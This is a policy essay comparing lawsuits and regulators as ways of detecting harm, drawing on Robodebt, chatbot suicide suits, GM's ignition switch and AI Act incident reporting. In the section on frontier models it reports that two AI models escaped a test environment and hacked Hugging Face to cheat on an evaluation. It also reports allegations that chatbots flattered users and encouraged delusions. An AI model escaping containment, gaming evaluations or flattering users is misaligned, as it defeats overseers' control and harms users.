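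McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would prefer fire-alarm oversight, because other people do the watching and legislators can concentrate on what their voters care about. But oversight that relies on people to raise the alarm leaves out those who don't know that something has happened to them.

A regulator that inspects AI hiring tools on its own initiative is patrolling, while a consumer association that sues over a chatbot is raising an alarm. Many regulators combine the two approaches, since they also act on complaints.

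Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that direct monitoring takes time the overseer could spend on other work, while an informed outsider may misreport the facts out of self-interest. In a reply, *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, Bawn (1994) stresses that the people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports aren't automatically credible. A report is easier to believe if it took substantial money or effort to make, if the reporter would suffer for lying, or if the reporter wants the same outcome as the listener.

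Filing a lawsuit costs money, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who files a baseless claim. A court complaint should therefore carry more weight than an angry online post, though that weight should fall as AI tools make complaints cheaper to write.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it is the best-documented case of an automated system harming hundreds of thousands of people while many others warned against it.

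A welfare agency should compare a person's benefits in each fortnight with their pay in that fortnight. Robodebt instead divided the annual income on file at the tax office by 26. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a six-month job and claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the student earned nothing. The department would then ask for benefits back unless the student could find the old payslips.

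Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme existed, that it would need a change in the law, but no change followed. In 2015, a senior official intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the plan for Cabinet, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

People who received demands could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions. The tribunal began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful, as a minister recalls in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Royal Commission, a later public inquiry into the scheme, counted at least 424 cases in which the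 tribunal found fault with averaging.

Few people heard about these decisions because the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings and the department never appealed against them. An appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. By not appealing, the department could keep averaging other people's income even after losing hundreds of cases.

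The warnings that did reach the public had little more effect. From December 2016 people shared their stories in the press and online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, acted early and opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised how the department treated people but did not call the scheme unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry.

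Official figures allow an estimate of the lead times. The department carried out 220,439 reviews of people's past income before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About 81% therefore came after the problems were public knowledge. Not every review led to a debt, let alone a false one, so this is only a rough measure of harm. If the reviews ran at a steady pace from early 2017 to October 2018, when the last version of the scheme began, their halfway point fell near the end of 2017. Carney's first decision came about nine months earlier.

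The first test case came about 14 months later, in February 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, which provides lawyers for people who can't afford them, helped Madeleine Masterton challenge her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the judge nothing to decide. In June Legal Aid tried again with Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt.

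To defend Amato's case, the government needed an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Eight weeks later the government stopped relying on it alone, and then agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. BTW Media notes that the court made these orders by consent, not after a contested trial of the whole scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet makes the stronger claim that the scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful, but by then the department was working for a rival party's government.

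Fraser and Stardust conclude that the threat of liability stopped Robodebt after tribunal decisions, news reports, the Ombudsman and a Senate committee had all failed to. The dates support this, although the two individual test cases probably did more to stop the scheme than the class action that made it famous. Lawyers filed the class action in November 2019, when the government was already abandoning income averaging.

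The class action was mainly about money. In November 2020 the government settled it by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. It also withdrew more than A$1 billion in debts. But it had promised in May to refund A$721 million, so the settlement itself added less than the headline figure suggests. (The lawyers had announced the class action in September 2019, and the prospect of it may well have encouraged the refund.)

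The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after hearing how much officials had known about the legal problem. Two mothers also told the Commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. The claimants had settled without most of the evidence about what officials knew. They went back to court in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

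The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important points of law. If the tribunal had published them in 2017, a journalist or a legal aid lawyer could have read Carney's reasoning two years before the first test case.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the developer of Replika, an AI companion app, to stop using Italian users' data. It relied on press reports and its own tests, and cited the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. American families did not begin suing over chatbots and suicide until the following year. But the order covered only one app in one country, and similar services kept growing elsewhere.

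Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations there. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, and it announced new safety measures at about the same time. Two Texas families sued on 9 December. Three days later Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI and other companies over children's safety and privacy.

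Garcia filed the first suit, but it did not concern the earliest death. The parents of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who died in November 2023 also blame Character.AI, but they did not sue until September 2025. Families may need a long time to find and read a child's conversations, and even longer to decide to talk about them publicly.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess their chatbots' effects on children. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats.

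The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm. If so, the company had the earliest warning in its own records, months before anyone outside could have sued or investigated.

### What officials took from the private complaints

Regulators sometimes draw explicitly on private lawsuits. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety and cited allegations from two private lawsuits as examples, though they were writing mainly in response to a Reuters report on Meta's internal rules for chatbots. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware mentioned the death of a young Californian in a letter to OpenAI.

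Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, when more than 20 other suits against the company were already pending. The state's complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has driven users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, with penalties that could run into billions. Families had been making the dangerous-product argument since 2024, and the Raines had already named Altman as a defendant.

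The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 relied on a different legal theory. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made false claims of safety. The states cite, for example, OpenAI's broken promise of more computing power for safety research and the minimum age of 12 or 13 it gave for its app. They need to show that OpenAI told the public something untrue about its product, but they don't have to prove that particular conversations caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

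The states' complaints allege some of the same harms as the families', including encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide. Both also claim that chatbots flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them talking. But the states also drew on whistleblowers, their own earlier suits against Meta, and OpenAI's disclosures about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They cite that incident as evidence that autonomous agents may commit computer crimes, a very different danger from the one the Raines had sued over.

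If several state officials repeat what one family alleged, the allegation still has only one source, so counting nine state suits as nine more warnings would be a mistake. The states can confirm the allegation if they obtain the company's records and find the same thing in them.

Most of the private suits are individual claims, and a California court is handling many of them together. They are poorly suited to a class action because the conversations, the user's state of mind and the cause of the harm differ from case to case. The claims in the proposed class action over children's data are easier to decide as a group, because OpenAI may have collected everyone's data in much the same way.

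Nobody can yet calculate a false-alarm rate for these cases. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms, so no jury will test those claims. The share of harms that lead to lawsuits is just as uncertain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. A chatbot may have harmed some of them, helped others and made no difference to the rest, and a few dozen lawsuits aren't enough to estimate the proportions.

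### General Motors' ignition switch

A case about car ignitions shows more clearly how a lawyer can find what a safety agency has missed. In some small General Motors cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a knee or a heavy key ring could knock the ignition key out of position while the car was moving, stopping the engine and preventing the airbags from inflating.

Drivers began complaining to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about stalling GM cars in 2003. The first known death came in July 2005. In 2007 an agency official proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate, citing 29 complaints, 14 field reports and four fatal crashes. A panel decided that the data showed no clear trend and declined to investigate. The agency reconsidered the matter in 2010 but did not open an investigation.

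The agency already had the explanation in its files. A Wisconsin state trooper who examined an October 2006 crash that killed two teenagers had connected the failed airbags with the position of the ignition key. University researchers who studied the same crash for the agency also noted this possible connection. But the panel was looking for an unusual number of failures and may not have considered this explanation.

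Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in her Cobalt in March 2010, a few days after taking it to a dealer because the engine had cut out. Her parents hired a lawyer, Lance Cooper, and sued GM in 2011. Cooper hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who bought a new ignition switch and compared it with Melton's. Although both switches had the same part number, a small spring-loaded part was longer in the new one, so the key took more force to turn.

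GM had approved an improved part in 2006 without changing its part number, which made it very hard to notice from the records that later cars were safer. In April 2013 Cooper questioned the engineer responsible for the switch under oath and showed him the difference between the old and new parts. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons that September for $5 million. It announced the first recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

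Hood had an advantage over the agency because he was examining one car and had a good reason to take its switch apart, while the agency was sorting thousands of complaints about every model on the road. But litigation also kept his discovery from the public. People kept driving the cars for the roughly nine months between Cooper's questions and the recall. Some families with earlier claims against GM had also settled confidentially.

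The agency's caution shows that avoiding false alarms can delay a real one. Its panel wanted to see a trend before accusing a manufacturer, which is reasonable when most complaints reveal no defect. An unannounced repair to a biased AI model could mislead an agency in the same way, because its statistics would mix results from before and after the repair.

The table puts the main dates side by side. For the ignition switch, it gives the suit that uncovered the cause.

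| | Robodebt | Character.AI | ChatGPT | Ignition switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known harm | 2015 | November 2023 (alleged) | April 2025 (death in the first suit) | July 2005 (first known death) |
| First private complaint | 2016, to the tribunal | October 2024, with the first suit | August 2025, with the first suit | 2003, to the safety agency |
| First suit | February 2019 | October 2024 | August 2025 | June 2011 |
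| First official action | January 2017, Ombudsman's inquiry | December 2024, Texas's investigation | September 2025, letter from two states and FTC orders | February 2014, inquiry into GM's delay |
| Correction | November 2019, end of reliance on averaging alone | November 2025, end of open-ended chats for minors | September 2025, parental controls | February 2014, recall |

The corrections differ in quality. The recall replaced the faulty part, while parental controls help only if a parent switches them on.

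### Who detects corporate fraud?

Government lawyers knew about Robodebt's legal problem in 2014, and GM engineers had noticed the stalling during tests by then. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) suggests that such insiders often matter. The study covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone outside the company's management.

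| Who exposed the fraud | Share of outside detections |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator | 7% |
| Claimants' law firms | 3% |
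| Shareholders | 3% |

Law firms discovered only 3% of the frauds, even though the researchers drew their sample from a database of class actions, so every fraud in it had led to a lawsuit. Dyck and colleagues explain that law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, which means somebody else has already broken the news. They add that the suits may still punish fraud and make other people's accusations more credible.

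The SEC and the industry regulators together account for 20%. The industry regulators' share was nearly twice the SEC's, although fraud against investors was not their main business. The study's explanation is that some people come across useful information during their normal work. By the same logic, a housing or banking supervisor might notice a faulty AI score before a specialist AI regulator does.

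Rewards also seem to matter. American law gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers when a company has defrauded it. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

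These proportions may not carry over to AI. A company's share price doesn't fall when its hiring tool becomes biased, so lawyers have no automatic signal and may have to detect more of the problems themselves. Short sellers also have no financial stake in whether a tenant score is fair.

The study also allows a rough guess about false alarms. The researchers started with 501 class actions against large American companies. They removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and some types of case that did not fit the study, which left 230. If every excluded suit was a false alarm, the rate was 54%. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the excluded suits were valid but outside the study's scope. It could also be higher, because companies usually settle without admitting anything, so some of the remaining cases may not have been frauds.

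### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Robodebt and the ignition switch are famous because warnings about them eventually led to action, after a great deal of harm. If an inspector persuades a company to repair a biased score in its first month, there may be no victims, lawsuit or news coverage. Famous cases therefore make regulators look slower than they are. They also leave out failures by both sides, because a harm that neither litigants nor regulators notice never becomes a case.

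Lead time also depends on how people respond to a warning. Carney's decision counts as early only because the department ignored it and kept reviewing people, hundreds of thousands of them. If the department had stopped the scheme that week, most of the harm would have come before the decision, and its lead time would be negative. A fair measure has to use the harm that would have followed if nobody had acted, which researchers can only estimate.

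Coverage is easier to study, and research on fraud offers a method. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this extra scrutiny to estimate how many frauds normally escape notice. Suppose new auditors find old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary detection exposes fraud at 1% of similar companies. If the two groups were equally honest, ordinary detection catches at most one fraud in three. The researchers also estimated one-third from the real data.

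An equivalent for AI would be an audit of randomly chosen tools. Suppose independent experts examine 200 hiring and tenant-screening tools and find serious faults in 40. They then check which of the 200 had already prompted a lawsuit or a regulator's public warning.

| Hypothetical result | Litigants | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Tools they had raised an alarm about | 14 | 8 |
| Of these, tools with a serious fault | 8 | 6 |
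| Coverage of the 40 faulty tools | 20% | 15% |
| False alarms | 43% | 25% |

With these invented numbers, litigants find more of the faulty tools, but regulators are more often right when they raise an alarm. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI.

Researchers who can't afford an audit might estimate the total number of faulty tools from the overlap between the two lists. If litigants found eight faulty tools and regulators found six, with two on both lists, litigants caught one-third of those the regulators found. If litigants catch the same share of all faulty tools, the total is 24, compared with the 40 found by the audit. This method underestimates the total when both sides notice the same conspicuous faults, or when regulators learn of a fault by reading a lawsuit, as the attorneys general did with chatbots.

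A fair comparison would also have to separate alarms from lawsuits. Consumer groups raised the alarm about DeepSeek's privacy policy and Instacart's price tests without suing anyone, so counting only court cases would miss both. The comparison would need two dates for each alarm, one for when somebody knew about the harm and one for when the public or an authority could have known. Cooper knew about the ignition switch defect by April 2013, and drivers learned of it in February 2014.

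## What can regulators do that litigants cannot, and how can they work together?

The main reason to want regulators as well as litigants is that regulators can demand a company's records before anyone is harmed. Brooke Melton's parents could sue General Motors only because their daughter had died in one of its cars. The federal safety agency could have demanded GM's records on the ignition switch without waiting for a death, but it twice decided not to investigate, which is a reason not to rely on regulators alone.

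### Four factors for choosing between lawsuits and rules

Economists distinguish liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, from regulation, which sets rules for the company in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors that help in choosing between them.

Two of the factors, knowledge and running costs, usually favour liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows about its product to prevent them, whereas a regulator that knows less may demand the wrong precautions. Courts also spend money mostly on products that have done harm, while inspectors must also check safe ones. The other two factors favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or it may not be sued because the victims never find out who harmed them. In both cases, the company expects to pay for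 less than the full harm, so it takes too little care.

The table applies the factors to three kinds of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | Hiring tool | Consumer chatbot | Frontier model that could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | The developer, if it has tested for bias | The company, though users can check many answers | The developer |
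| Can the company pay? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Can it escape suit? | Often, because applicants don't know why they failed | Rarely over a false answer, more easily over psychological harm | Possibly, if nobody can trace the harm to it |
| Which costs less to run? | Probably routine tests, since a lawsuit takes years | Lawsuits, since there are too many chatbots to inspect | Regulation, since there are few developers |

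Liability works well for a case like the clinic's chatbot. A consumer association exposed the false titles with three questions, and inspecting every chatbot in Germany would cost far more than suing the businesses whose chatbots mislead people.

Litigation is poorly suited to preventing bias in hiring tools. Suppose a biased tool costs applicants $10 million a year, and there is a one in ten chance that they discover the bias and win. The developer then expects to pay $1 million a year, so it won't spend $2 million on a repair that would prevent $10 million in harm. In theory, a court could multiply the damages by ten to make up for the cases nobody noticed, but judges rarely know how many there were. A regulator can require a yearly bias test without knowing that number.

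In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better for society than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause.

### Why damages can't prevent a catastrophe

Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could remove the risk for $2 billion. The precaution is worth taking, because the expected damage is $10 billion. But if the developer owns only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that in court, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A developer that cared only about its own money would save the $2 billion and accept the risk. Multiplying the damages doesn't help, because the developer couldn't pay even the original sum.

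A court could in principle issue an injunction before a model causes a disaster, but claimants would struggle to get one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that people who sue over a future injury must show that it is "certainly impending". A disaster that a model might cause some day would be unlikely to meet that test. An EU consumer association doesn't have to prove a loss, but it still has to show a breach of a rule that protects consumers.

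Lawsuits can deal with smaller failures that come before a catastrophe. When eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they cited a July incident in which two of the company's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

So two of Shavell's factors are strong reasons to regulate frontier models, and the small number of developers makes it affordable. The knowledge factor is a reason not to, because a regulator that knows less than the developer can easily write bad rules. Requiring developers to report incidents and open their records to inspectors reduces that disadvantage.

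### Powers that need no victim

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause, so an unannounced repair like GM's new switch could break the rule.

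Discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental rights, so a developer that found its hiring tool unlawfully rejecting disabled people would have to report it even if no applicant had noticed. Inspections matter too, because a developer that never checked for discrimination would have nothing to report.

Under Article 74, the authority can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. It can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The patients suing UnitedHealth waited 28 months for a ruling on what they could see, and the judge refused them the source code and the data behind the program.

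Because both articles concern high-risk systems, authorities probably can't use these powers before December 2027. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

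The Hugging Face incident shows that a reporting duty can miss a serious event. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the EU, but it may not have been required to (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The hack happened during a test, and the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law didn't cover the hack either, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen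 the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Both take effect in January 2027, and New York's allows only 72 hours for a report. When legislators define an incident as an event that causes injury, they give up much of regulators' advantage over litigants. A near miss leaves no victim who could sue, so a report may be the only way for outsiders to learn of it.

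### What the New York audit found

New York City began enforcing its rules on yearly bias audits of hiring tools in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

The city's consumer agency checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped it spot more.

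The agency relied mainly on complaints, but those were hard to make. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a breach lasting a year, but these fines do little to deter employers when the agency misses most breaches.

The 17 problems were only potential, because nobody had given the companies a chance to answer. The city has accepted most of the recommendations, including routing complaints better and having employers demonstrate the tools. These changes would probably help, since much of the failure came from procedures rather than the law.

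### Are European authorities ready?

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. On 17 June, a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, listed nine states that had designated both required types of authority. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had designated none. Germany was among the 12, because its parliament had not yet passed the necessary law.

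Even the nine may not all be ready. The tracker includes Denmark, which named its authorities in a 2025 law. But in August 2026 B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a supervisor and that Danes still had no national route for complaints. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's duties.

The AI Office has started work with a small staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan, and Uuk put the safety unit at about 40 in October. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office used its new powers for the first time in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

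The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's hacking incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A private claimant would have had to bring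 a case before asking the Commission's questions, but a regulator that can't verify the answers still depends on the company's honesty.

### What Washington leaves to private claimants

A regulator can also have the necessary powers and decide not to use them. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear disparate-impact claims will make decisions based on race to avoid them. For example, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

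Defenders of disparate impact can reply that Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991, and that an employer can avoid liability by using a better test instead of a quota. The legal advisers accept a narrow version of the theory, as a way to uncover intentional discrimination, with three limits that would make cases over hiring software much harder:

- An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Most screening software could probably pass that test.
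- Claimants would have to show, even in their first complaint, that one specific practice caused the disparity. That is hard when several programs screen the same application.
- Claimants would have to produce evidence of an equally effective alternative that does less harm. They can rarely do that before they have seen the model.

According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the commission. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) adds that the opinion can't protect employers from private suits or state enforcement. The opinion also doesn't address the separate statute on age discrimination, so it doesn't directly affect the age claim against Workday.

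Private claimants must therefore do more of the work with less help. Economists who test employers' hiring practices told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years. If employers stop testing, claimants will have fewer test results to obtain through lawsuits. Lawyers also expect the opinion to support a future Supreme Court challenge to the 1971 ruling that created the theory. If that challenge succeeded, private claimants could lose the theory too.

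### A regulator's finding as evidence

A follow-on action is a private case that relies on a regulator's earlier finding, so claimants do not have to prove the breach again. Under Article 15 of the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, any party seeking redress can use a final decision by a court or authority in any member state as evidence against the same company over the same practice. For example, a Portuguese consumer association could rely on a Swedish decision about a chatbot that misled customers in both countries.

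These conditions limit how useful a regulator's decision is to litigants. A decision is final only when it can no longer be appealed, and appeals take years. Norway's 2021 fine against the dating app Grindr was still before the courts in 2024. By the time a decision is final, a company may have replaced its model and can argue that using the new one is a different practice. Judges also decide how much weight to give the decision. Under EU competition law, by contrast, a national authority's final finding of a breach binds the courts of its own country in damages cases.

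Article 16 stops the time limits on consumers' claims from running while an association's injunction case is pending, but it doesn't mention regulators' investigations. Consumers who wait for a regulator to finish could therefore lose their claims unless national law protects them.

Many investigations end without a finding that litigants can use. DoNotPay, the seller of the "robot lawyer", accepted the FTC's order without admitting the allegations. American antitrust law lets private claimants use a judgment won by the government as initial proof, but not one the defendant agreed to before any testimony. Companies therefore have a strong reason to settle early with officials. Even a usable finding proves only the breach. The patients whose records went to DeepMind had a regulator's finding against the hospital trust, but their group claim failed.

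### Complaints, briefs and court files

Litigants can also send what they know to a regulator. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The AI Office has separate channels for the public, for businesses that build on other companies' models and for whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Italy's quick action against DeepSeek followed a similar complaint under data protection law.

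Complaints fail if no authority exists to receive them, as in parts of the EU, or if they go to the wrong office, as in New York. Even when an authority does receive a complaint, the AI Act only requires it to take the complaint into account. The GDPR is stricter, because a person who hears nothing from a data protection authority for three months can go to court.

The American car safety agency collects this information without relying on complainants. Since 2003, carmakers have had to send it regular reports of deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles, including claims made in lawsuits. An AI regulator could require the same of developers and so learn about confidential settlements. But GM was sending such reports while people were dying in its cars, so the regulator would also need staff who can interpret them.

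Regulators can support private claimants by filing briefs that explain how they read the law. Federal departments did this in the SafeRent case, and the employment commission did it for Derek Mobley. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, though they can still find it persuasive. Politics is the larger obstacle, because after the June opinion the commission is unlikely to support another claim like Mobley's and could file briefs for employers instead.

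In the EU, the Digital Markets Act lets a national court ask the Commission for an opinion and lets the Commission send the court its own observations. The AI Act seems to have no equivalent. Such exchanges also take too long for urgent cases like the one over Meta's AI training.

Litigants could help regulators most by sharing evidence from lawsuits, but protective orders usually stop lawyers from passing it on. After the General Motors ignition switch recall, the US car safety agency, NHTSA, tried to solve this problem. In 2016 it advised litigants and judges to include an exception in protective orders and settlements so that safety information could reach the agency. The advice isn't binding, and a company can refuse to settle unless the exception is dropped. A rule that made the exception automatic for AI safety evidence would prevent this. Companies would object that they would then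 fight harder over every document, and in some cases they probably would. Limiting the exception to test results and incident records would give them less to fight about.

### Do private suits undercut regulators?

One objection is that private suits produce conflicting rulings. A regulator can issue one set of instructions to an industry, while two courts may read the same law differently and leave companies unsure what to do. A failed private suit can also discourage a regulator from acting. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his plan to stop Meta's training after taking the Cologne ruling into account.

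But the Irish and Hamburg authorities had disagreed about that training before any judge ruled. Regulators can also contradict their own earlier positions. The American employment commission supported a disparate-impact claim over hiring software in 2024, then welcomed an opinion against its own guidelines in 2026, according to the Justice Department's announcement. Courts at least can resolve their disagreements, because a higher court can decide the question for everyone. But that takes years, and companies have to choose how to train their models in the meantime.

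The other objection is that companies will report less if claimants can use the reports against them. OpenAI published details of the Hugging Face incident, and eight states then quoted its disclosures in their complaints. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less about an incident of its own.

Cartel enforcement provides some evidence. Competition authorities usually cancel the fine of the first cartel member to confess, but confessing exposes that company to lawsuits from the cartel's customers. According to OECD figures, applications for this leniency fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021, while European countries were making private damages claims easier. Many competition lawyers blame those claims. The timing fits, but private suits can't be the whole explanation, because American companies have confessed in large numbers since the 1990s even though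 private claimants there can win triple damages.

Fear of lawsuits can also make companies look for faults, since a developer that finds a bias early will owe less. This objection applies mainly to voluntary reports, because a developer that hides an incident it must report risks a fine, although California's maximum of $1 million is small compared with what a large class action can cost.

Legislators can keep a developer's incident reports to regulators out of court while still letting claimants use its logs, tests and internal messages. American aviation law already makes a similar distinction. Claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages case, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. European law similarly keeps a cartel member's confession from claimants but lets them seek the company's older documents.

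Claimants would still need to know about an incident before they could ask for those records. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. That protects trade secrets and security details, but a family harmed by a model can't tell from a summary whether the developer had reported the same fault months earlier. A short public notice with the model's name, the date and the type of harm would give claimants enough information to request the records.
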